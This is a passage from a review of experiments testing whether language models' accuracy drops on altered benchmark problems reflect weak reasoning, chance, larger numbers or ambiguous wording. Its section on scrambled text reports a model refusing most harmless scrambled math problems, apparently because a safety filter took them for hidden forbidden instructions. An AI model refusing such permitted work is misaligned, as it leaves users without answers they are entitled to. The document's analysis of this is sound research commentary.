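Two of the four significant results for individual models may come from a mistake in the original results table. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version got 50% and 33% of the original problems right, yet the table gives both 25.6% on the variants, with the same standard deviation. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have identical variant results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the models and found that Gemma 7B did 0.3 points worse on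 the variants, instead of 24.4 points worse, and Llama 3 8B did 7.6 points worse, instead of 13.6 points better.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to Ivanova and her co-authors in a revised version of their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. They had used a test that compares the 50 variant scores with the original score, and nearly all the drops they examined were significant. But this test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems. For Phi-3.5-mini, even a drop of one point, or one original problem, would have counted as significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the results were not significant under their critics' assumptions.

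Mirzadeh and colleagues also argued that the critics were asking the wrong question. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so a model that solves the original should solve every renamed version, which Gemma 2 9B did not. This is a reasonable definition of perfect stability, but a model that reasons well and occasionally slips would also fail it. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that people slip too, but expected this to be very rare on such easy problems.

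### A separate difficulty for each template

The analysis by Ivanova and colleagues had a weakness of its own. It treated the originals and variants as unrelated questions, which makes a real drop harder to detect. Długosz and colleagues instead used a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty. If *p* is the chance that a language model solves a question made from template *t*, then

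ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *u*ₜ + *bV*

Here *a* sets the general level, *u*ₜ is higher for easier templates, and *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The coefficient *b* measures how much harder the variants are after allowing for the template. For Gemma 2 9B, *b* was about −0.84, which multiplies the odds of success by 0.43. If the model has a 90% chance of solving a template's original, its odds are 9 to 1, so its odds on a variant are 3.87 to 1, or a chance of about 79%.

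To see whether chance could explain a result, the researchers re-estimated *b* 2,000 times, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. If nearly all the estimates have the same sign, the drop probably doesn't depend on a few unusual templates.

They applied the method to 20 of the original 25 models, all with public weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Eight showed a significant drop. But 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if no model had really changed. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still had a significant drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

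The drops that weren't statistically significant were not necessarily zero. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5.3 points. Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not significant, although a smaller drop of 6.9 points was significant for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics. With only 100 original problems, a test can easily miss drops of this size. The 19 declines also aren't independent evidence, since many of the models are related and all of them answered the same problems. If the numbers in the original problems happened to be easy, every model would look worse on the variants.

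### Larger numbers in the variants

The original numbers were smaller. The toy template sets the total number of toys between 100 and 500, while the original total was 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that with smaller ranges, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% with the published ranges. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

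In the revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the variants had somewhat larger numbers but argued that models could handle them. They checked the calculations Gemma 2 9B had written out and found that 98.9% were correct on the originals and 98.3% on the variants. At these rates, the model would get all the calculations in a three-calculation problem right about 96.7% of the time on the originals and 95.0% on the variants. Arithmetic errors would explain less than two points of this model's eight-point drop.

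Długosz and colleagues measured the difference across the whole set and found a clear shift towards larger numbers. They then added each question's "number load", the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, to their statistical model. Making a number ten times as large raises the load by one. The original toy problem has a load of 5.1, and the variant with 238 toys has a load of 7.4. After this adjustment, the drop remained significant for four of the eight models.

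The adjustment does not show that large numbers fully explain the drop in the other four models. For Phi-3.5-mini, it moved the odds multiplier from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no drop. For Gemma 2B, it moved the multiplier only from 0.42 to 0.49. The estimated drop was nearly as large as before, but too uncertain to count as significant.

A single wrong answer can also combine both kinds of error. Mistral 7B Instruct added the 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from this sum, got −80, and responded that the problem contained an error. Even if it had added correctly, it would have subtracted in the wrong direction.

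### Failure profiles

To learn more about the causes, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models the same problems in four other formats. One reworded the worked examples, and another made the model list the given quantities and the goal before solving the problem. In the other two, the model wrote a short Python program, so the computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the variant gap in points for five of the models. A negative gap means that the model did better on the variants.

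| Model | Original format | Reworded | Listed quantities | Simple program | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 8.0 | 17.0 | −3.6 | Arithmetic |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | 10.1 | −2.5 | 0.6 | Losing track of quantities |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Patterns from training |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.3 | −3.9 | Patterns from training |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | −7.1 | Handling format and problem together |

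Phi-2 is the most informative case because it had by far the largest drop, and the drop disappeared when it wrote programs instead of doing the arithmetic itself. It solved 66.6% of the variants with programs and 39.7% with ordinary answers. It could evidently work out what to calculate for many problems that it otherwise got wrong, so its failures are poor evidence that it couldn't reason about them.

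The other explanations are less certain. Listing the quantities closed Gemma 2B's gap, but partly because accuracy on the originals fell from 19% to 12%. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer in the two new prose formats, which suggests it had trouble with those formats but doesn't explain its gap in the original format. Długosz and colleagues attributed the gaps for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral to learned patterns because they found no other explanation. They present all of these causes as hypotheses, which researchers would have to test by examining the models' internal workings.

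### Irrelevant or ambiguous?

Neither statistical analysis explains the much larger drops on GSM-NoOp. For GPT-4o, new names and numbers made almost no difference, but adding statements meant to be irrelevant lowered accuracy by about 32 points. This may be because the statements were not clearly irrelevant. Details in math problems usually matter, so a solver might reasonably take the remark about small kiwis as a hint not to count them.

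An independent rerun in March 2026 tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new additions for 1,000 of the variants, guided by examples from the original paper. On the 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the additions to be truly irrelevant. On those questions, the drops were between zero and two points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

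Some of the additions that failed the check plainly could change the answer. In one, officials later counted three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. A model that changes its answer in response may be reading the problem correctly. In an addition that passed, some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls.

The rerun is strong evidence that ambiguity can cause a drop as large as the one seen in 2024, but weaker evidence that ambiguity caused that drop. Nobody outside the original team can check how many of the original statements were ambiguous. At least one of the published examples is clear. In it, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, prices were 10% lower last year, and the task is to calculate what he should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

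The filtering also has problems. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the additions, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection. But both judges are language models, and they may share the weakness that the test is meant to detect. If a model wrongly leaves small kiwis out of the count, it may also label the remark about them ambiguous, and the filter would then remove the questions that expose the error. People answering the same questions would have provided an independent check, but the rerun had no human participants. The sample of 117 is also small enough to hide a modest drop, since its margin of error is about four points at 95% accuracy.

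*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* avoided much of this difficulty by building each problem from a diagram of how its quantities depend on one another, then adding quantities that the answer did not depend on. These additions still significantly affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain every failure of this kind.

### Which conclusions hold up

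Many small models of 2024 probably did somewhat worse when the names and numbers changed. Długosz and colleagues also found drops in their rerun, and nearly all Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, although GSM1k's makers had matched the size of the answers. All 25 models did much worse on GSM-NoOp as written, but part of that drop may be due to the questions rather than the models.

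The experiment never adequately supported the general conclusion that models were incapable of reasoning. The spread between sets was no larger than chance would produce, and GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the ordinary variants. Phi-2's results show that even a large gap between scores on the original problems and the variants can come from arithmetic errors. A model can also make a real reasoning mistake on one problem and reason correctly on another, so the failures on GSM-NoOp could not show a general inability to reason.

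The original changes have little effect on newer models. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. When the team also rewrote the stories but kept the numbers and answers, the same models scored 6.7 to 8.7 points lower than on GSM8K. People checked the rewritten problems, but the team had first discarded many that three other models all solved, so the remaining set was harder.

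*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reports larger drops, of 12 to 26 points, for DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS after a program changed the numbers in GSM8K problems. The researchers started from problems that GPT-OSS had already solved, so its accuracy could not rise. On two sets of simpler problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

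Irrelevant statements may still lower accuracy on harder problems. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average (95% confidence interval about 7 to 18), and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu designed the passages to leave the answers unchanged, but has withheld the problems to keep them out of training data. Researchers can request them, and a human audit would show whether the passages are more clearly irrelevant than the remark about the kiwis.

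## Other variant experiments on puzzles, mathematics and medicine

The GSM-Symbolic experiment left open how much chance and larger numbers explained its results. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) addressed both with a much simpler problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has, for example, three brothers and six sisters. The answer is seven, always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

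### The Alice problem

The researchers wrote four versions of the problem that differ only in the numbers, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times per prompt. GPT-4 (June 2023) answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. That difference is too large to be luck, since over 60 attempts a model with an even chance of success would typically score six or seven points above or below 50%. Hard arithmetic can't explain it either, because none of the numbers is above 7. Across the four versions, GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, and most other models of the time scored below 40%. Taking a model's most common answer over repeated attempts would not help, because on the versions it usually failed, that answer was wrong.

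Three control problems kept Alice's family but changed the question to how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The first requires understanding the family but no arithmetic, and the third has the same answer as the original question. Models that nearly always failed the original did well on all three, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. The controls leave out one step, seeing the family from the brother's side. An inability to take this step would explain a model's low average, but not why GPT-4 managed the step with one pair of numbers and not with another.

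A model can also be right by accident. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, so a model that wrongly repeats the number of brothers gives the correct answer. The researchers read the weaker models' responses and corrected for such accidents. When the better models gave the right answer, their reasoning was also right.

Four versions of one problem are still a very small sample. Sixty attempts at each show precisely how models do on those four, but give little information about other problems. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge the lack of variety. Numbers from 1 to 7 allow only 49 pairs, so a tester could at least run them all and find out how many the models do badly on.

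The team released the problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. That model solved nearly every version of the original problem but did badly on a new version that mentions both Alice and a brother called Bob. To test whether leaked items could produce this pattern, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the one with Alice and Bob. The experiment shows that a leak can produce this pattern. It doesn't show that a leak caused Claude's results, because the new version may simply be harder.

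Nezhurina and colleagues left out both of these problems when they tested reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, because the models might have seen them in training. They used other versions instead, including one that replaced the brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on that version and o1-mini 52.9%, far above models that answered without long reasoning, but their accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong variation, but its results list it among those with weak variation.

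A version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning had the lowest score. It solved 94.3% of a well-known set of competition problems but only 0.3% of the problems about friends. A score so close to zero suggests one consistent mistake, perhaps a misreading of the sentence the researchers added to prevent ambiguity. The control problems were about Alice's family, not her friends, so they can't rule this out.

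### Puzzles with one condition changed

Changing the numbers in the Alice problem doesn't change the method for solving it. Other experiments change a condition so that the familiar answer to a puzzle becomes wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who used the puzzle in which all the ants walk clockwise, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one classic, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days, but a model still chose them, saying they would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

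Leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o, an older model that answers without long reasoning, scored 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, and failed only three that GPT-4o solved. The improvement between Anthropic's models was less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, but failed 25 that the older model solved, and chance could easily produce a net gain of 12.

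Some of the official answers are debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. In the answer key, the explanation is that the dog is bald. Human graders compared each response with the key and did not consider whether another explanation was plausible, so they could mark a reasonable guess wrong. The 59.7% figure is therefore a less exact measure of reasoning than it appears to be.

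Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, set stricter rules for their variants. They asked 17 people to collect simple puzzles in Chinese and change each as little as possible, so that the new version had one reasonable answer but took a completely different idea to solve. One original asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other will meet, and its variant has them drive away from each other, so they never meet. The benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 such text pairs, and in 32 of them the altered problem has no solution. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

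| Model | Originals | Variants | Variants, with an instruction to read literally | Unsolvable variants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 3.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% | 10.6% |

The models might have assumed that a problem about two cars driving apart contained a misprint, and answered the usual question instead. To test this explanation, the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so assumed misprints explain a small part of it. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Models often became too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair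 because the question had not defined fairness.

Telling o1 that the problem was correct raised its score on the unsolvable variants from 13.8% to 26.9%, although the instruction could also have encouraged it to look for a solution where there was none. Adding a worked example of another unsolvable problem raised the score to 41.3%. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3% with the same help.

The low scores don't show how often the models recited the old answer rather than making some other mistake. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and it may not be the best judge of altered puzzles because it gets them wrong itself.

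Results on a smaller set of 57 picture puzzles, many of them based on famous optical illusions, suggest that recognising a famous problem helps a model solve the original but makes it more likely to get an altered version wrong. GPT-4.5 got 91.2% of the original pictures right and 17.9% of the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the originals, with 57.5%, but better on the altered pictures, with 33.7%. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely than Anthropic's to name the illusion before answering.

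### Competition problems with new conditions

It is usually clear that a variant of an elementary-looking puzzle is no harder than the original, but this is less clear in advanced mathematics. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had doctoral students write two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. The original method still solves the simple variant, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard one.

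One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random and asks for the chance that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a random order, and the problem asks for the chance that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. This requires three consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle one. The second presenter has the middle seat one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the variant correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

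The 18 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4% on the same three sets. Drops on the simple variants were mostly small and came mainly from problems in MATH's training set. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 45.1% on the originals to 35.4% on the simple variants for those problems, but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% for problems in the test set.

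The much larger drop on the hard variants is difficult to interpret because Huang and colleagues asked for problems that need "harder problem-solving skills". *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that these edits also make the problems more complex. To estimate how much of the drop came from memory, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each model on hard variants of problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed 40% of those errors to a remembered method or assumption for o1-mini, and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

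Based on only 20 errors, the true share of o1-mini's errors caused by reciting could be from about 20% to 64%. If it is 40%, reciting would account for failures on roughly 8 of every 100 hard variants, about half of the model's drop. The rest would come from ordinary errors such as missed cases and wrong algebra.

Showing a model the original problem and its solution could also mislead it on the hard variant. On Yan and colleagues' puzzles, however, the same kind of help raised scores by about five points on average. The original may help when the difference is easy to spot and hurt when the old method still seems to apply.

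### Scrambled text and refusals

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, without changing the mathematics. Some changes add "not not" before words, or swap words for their opposites and provide a key. Others reverse the letters of each word, mix two problems together, or write the problem into a grid that must be read back and forth along the rows or up and down the columns. The prompt explains how to undo each change except the double negatives, which need no key.

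Among the leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Smaller models with public weights did much worse. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and some models scored zero on particular changes. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, and reversing or separating the letters breaks up the familiar chunks. On the 2024 problems, even Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99% when the snake ran along the rows to 65% when it ran along the columns.

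Decoding is extra work, so a model may fail before it reaches the mathematics. The researchers call the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they tested no people, and copying a long problem out of a grid takes patience and is easy to get wrong. They also counted an answer as wrong when it reached the length limit of 32,000 tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes. Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens on average when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and got none of those problems right. A direct control would be to ask each model only to write out the decoded problem. If a model did so correctly and then failed to solve the problem, decoding would not be the cause.

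The researchers instead tried a test with no decoding. They put several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last. All the models with public weights became less accurate on the last problem when others came before it, and the leading commercial models were less affected.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the leading models. Its accuracy fell by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer, including on the vast majority of prompts that rearranged individual characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, a trick that people use.

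A refusal and a wrong solution both score zero, but they are different faults. A user can see a refusal at once and rephrase the problem or try another model, but may act on a wrong solution because it can look just like a right one. A wrong solution is also some evidence that the model can't solve the problem in that form, whereas a model that refuses hasn't attempted the problem. A developer may be able to reduce refusals by adjusting a filter, without improving the model's mathematics.

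A tester should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right, gets 5 wrong and refuses 55. Its accuracy is 40% on all the problems and 89% on those it attempted. The 89% would be misleading if the model refused mainly the harder problems. The 40% is the relevant figure for a user who needs every scrambled document processed.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

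A well-known dispute about reasoning models concerns problems that were longer and harder, not just altered. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested early-2025 reasoning models on puzzles that they made larger step by step. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero on large ones.

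One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. The method stays the same, but there are many more chances to make a mistake. If a solver makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will finish seven disks without a mistake about 88% of the time and ten disks about 36% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply without any change in how the solver reasons.

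Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could write, and that models sometimes recognised this and stopped. The models did well when he instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks.

The length limit is a good explanation for the failures on the very largest towers, but not for all the failures. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, although a model that works out the moves before listing them needs more. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were well below the token limit. Writing a program that solves the puzzle is also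 a different task from listing the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may have memorized the program.

Lawsen's other objection concerned a puzzle about pairs of people crossing a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the test included such cases. A marking program that looks for a valid list of moves fails every response to these cases, including the correct response that the crossing is impossible, so the failures don't measure the models' ability. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, included unsolvable problems on purpose and gave credit for recognising them.

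Nezhurina and colleagues point out that Shojaee's design varies difficulty and solution length, while theirs keeps both constant. Failure on a tower of ten disks is a limitation for anyone who needs a model to carry out a thousand moves without a tool, but it is not evidence of brittleness, because taller towers are harder.

### Altered medical questions

A variant of a medical question must still have a clinically correct answer, and checking this takes expert judgement. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set modelled on licensing examinations, and changed only the correct option, replacing it with "None of the other answers". For example, if the right response to a patient's symptoms was reassurance, that option disappeared and the solver had to reject all the others. A clinician checked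 100 altered questions, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

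These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two reasoning models, at the top of the table, dropped the least. The paper's text gives different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but the drops in the table match its counts of correct answers. The limits of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, as if the researchers had calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68. The large drops would remain after any correction, but DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions.

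Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on the original and altered questions, because the medicine is the same. However, the alteration changes the task. Many examination questions ask for the best of the available options, which a solver can find by comparing them. On the altered questions, the solver has to decide whether the best remaining option is good enough, and a cautious doctor might well choose a second-best treatment over none of those listed. The team had to leave out about a third of the altered questions, so the alteration often failed to produce a question with the intended answer.

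Physicians' results on the same 68 questions would show how much harder the altered form is, but the researchers tested no physicians. Two easier controls would also help. A tester could replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and leave the correct one in place. If accuracy fell there too, the unfamiliar option would explain part of the original drop. The tester could also remove the options. A model that then recommends reassurance knows the answer, whichever option it picks on the altered form.

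*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), a later medical study, examines how models respond to interference over several turns of conversation. Before any interference, GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% on MedQA and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.2%, so the unaltered questions hardly distinguished them.

*MedEinst* (2026) comes closer to the work of diagnosis. It pairs an ordinary case with a very similar one in which a few details point to a different disease. A pair might describe two men with sudden chest pain, one with signs of a heart attack and the other with signs of a tear in the main artery, for which the usual drugs against clots could be deadly. The main score is the *bias trap rate*:

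bias trap rate = pairs in which the model solves the ordinary case and repeats its diagnosis on the altered one / pairs in which it solves the ordinary case

If a model solves 80 ordinary cases and gives the same diagnosis for the altered versions of 20 of them, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes cases whose ordinary version the model couldn't solve. *MedEinst* concludes that reasoning models still repeat the original diagnosis on altered cases.

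*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (March 2026) lists the "None of the other answers" test among the work still to be done on GPT-5. The results in the table are therefore best read as describing models that are now well out of date.

### Newer models and human solvers

Scores from different experiments can't be combined into one trend, because the variants differ so much in difficulty. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable and suggest that newer models cope much better with changes that don't affect the answer. In tests of rewording, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences and padding, Golsefid found that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, always kept at least 80% of their original accuracy. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, fell below that level with the mildest irrelevant additions.

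The amount of reasoning may matter as much as the date. In the Brittlebench experiment, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and lost about nine points when typing errors were added. In the experiment by Golikov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting and lost 3% on average, even though the changes were much more severe. The two experiments used different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

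Models have struggled for longer with changes that make the familiar answer wrong. On Mukhopadhyay's variants, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o but still failed two in five. On the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored Claude Opus 4.6 by 51 points without extended reasoning. Both models date from early 2026, so models of the same generation can differ more than successive generations do.

The models in Golsefid's experiment had the most trouble with impossible premises. All four detected missing information at least 92% of the time, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini detected an impossible premise only 7% or 8% of the time. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, did so 47% of the time, so detecting impossible premises did not improve with general ability. GPT-4o mini also graded these responses, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human grades.

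None of these experiments includes the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may have overcome the remaining weaknesses. A good score on the published puzzles would not show that they have, because the puzzles about Alice, the lions and the two cars have all been online long enough to enter training data. Testers would need new variants, preferably of puzzles that no earlier experiment has altered.

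People can fail in a similar way. *MedEinst* is named after the Einstellung effect, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins studied in 1942. He gave people a series of problems about measuring water with three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 quarts and the target was 100 quarts, which people could get by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21 and then pouring off 3 twice. The same steps solved the next few problems. A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The same steps give 42 here, and many people failed to see that they only had to fill the 28-quart jar and pour off 3.

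The adults who did better than most models on the altered riddles had solved only half of the original ones, so many of them probably didn't remember an answer that could mislead them. A closer comparison would test people who know the original riddles well, as Luchins did with his jar problems, and count how often they give the old answer to the altered riddle.

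## Testing on kinds of task absent from training

Altered puzzles and fresh problems mostly belong to kinds of task that models have been trained on. To test a model on a new kind of task, a tester first has to know that the training data contains no examples of it. This is hard to show because most developers keep their training data secret, and the data runs to trillions of words. Finding one example proves that a kind of task is present, but a search that finds none may have covered the wrong text or used the wrong search terms.

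Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* after inventing rules for fictional languages. They searched eight public collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found one phrase a few times, in unrelated contexts. They accept that such checks can't prove that the rules were absent from the models' training data. One of the models was GPT-4o, whose training data is secret.

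A model's reasoning sometimes shows that a task is familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some of the foundation's older grid puzzles as tables of digits, without telling it that the digits stood for colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which is the colour code those puzzles use on the web.

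### What makes a task new to a model

A kind of task is *novel* relative to a training set if the set contains no examples of it or of any other kind of task that the same procedure would solve. The second condition excludes tasks that differ from familiar ones only in presentation. In one game, for example, two players take turns choosing unused numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to playing noughts and crosses on a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A model trained on noughts and crosses may therefore already have the strategy for the number game, even if its training set contained no examples of that game.

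Novelty in this sense is relative to a training set, so a task can be novel for one model and routine for its successor. Novelty is also a matter of degree, since even the strangest task comes with instructions in ordinary words or shapes.

The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* use a rough measure of how much two tasks share. Their tasks are small computer games. Let *ℓ*(*A*) and *ℓ*(*B*) be the lengths of programs that solve games *A* and *B*, and *ℓ*(*AB*) the length of one program that solves both. They treat the games as too similar if

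*ℓ*(*AB*) ≤ ½[*ℓ*(*A*) + *ℓ*(*B*)]

This test is lenient and excludes little besides near duplicates. If each game takes at least 100 lines to solve, the pair fails only if a single program of 100 lines solves both. If the pair needed 120 lines, the games would count as distinct even though the second added only 20. The test also compares the games only with one another, not with a model's training data.

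Testers have tried four designs, which secure novelty in different ways.

| Design | What keeps the answers out of training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld task types | The developer leaves them out | Outsiders can't do it, and related tasks remain |
| Invented tasks | Someone makes them up, or a program generates them at random | Developers can practise on lookalikes once the format is public |
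| Questions nobody can answer yet | The answers don't exist | The methods may be familiar |
| Prediction from measured abilities | Nothing, since the tester predicts results on a new task from results on old ones | The new task may need something the tester never measured |

### Withheld task types

The most direct design is to train a model on many kinds of task, leave some kinds out, and test it on those. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google did this in 2021 for *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, summarising and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned a large model, called FLAN, on written instructions for every group but one, tested it on that group, and repeated the process for other groups. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

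FLAN did better on withheld groups of tasks when Wei and colleagues tuned it on more of the other groups, which is evidence that it had learned something general about following instructions. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same tuning made performance on withheld tasks worse.

Victor Sanh and colleagues got a similar result in the same year with a model called T0. They withheld four kinds of task from its training, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for those tasks, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger.

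Both teams withheld the tasks only from the tuning stage. The models had already learned to predict a great deal of web text, which contains many arguments about whether one thing follows from another. The boundaries between kinds of task were also unclear. When Wei and colleagues tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another, they also withheld tasks about whether two sentences mean the same thing, because practice at one might help with the other.

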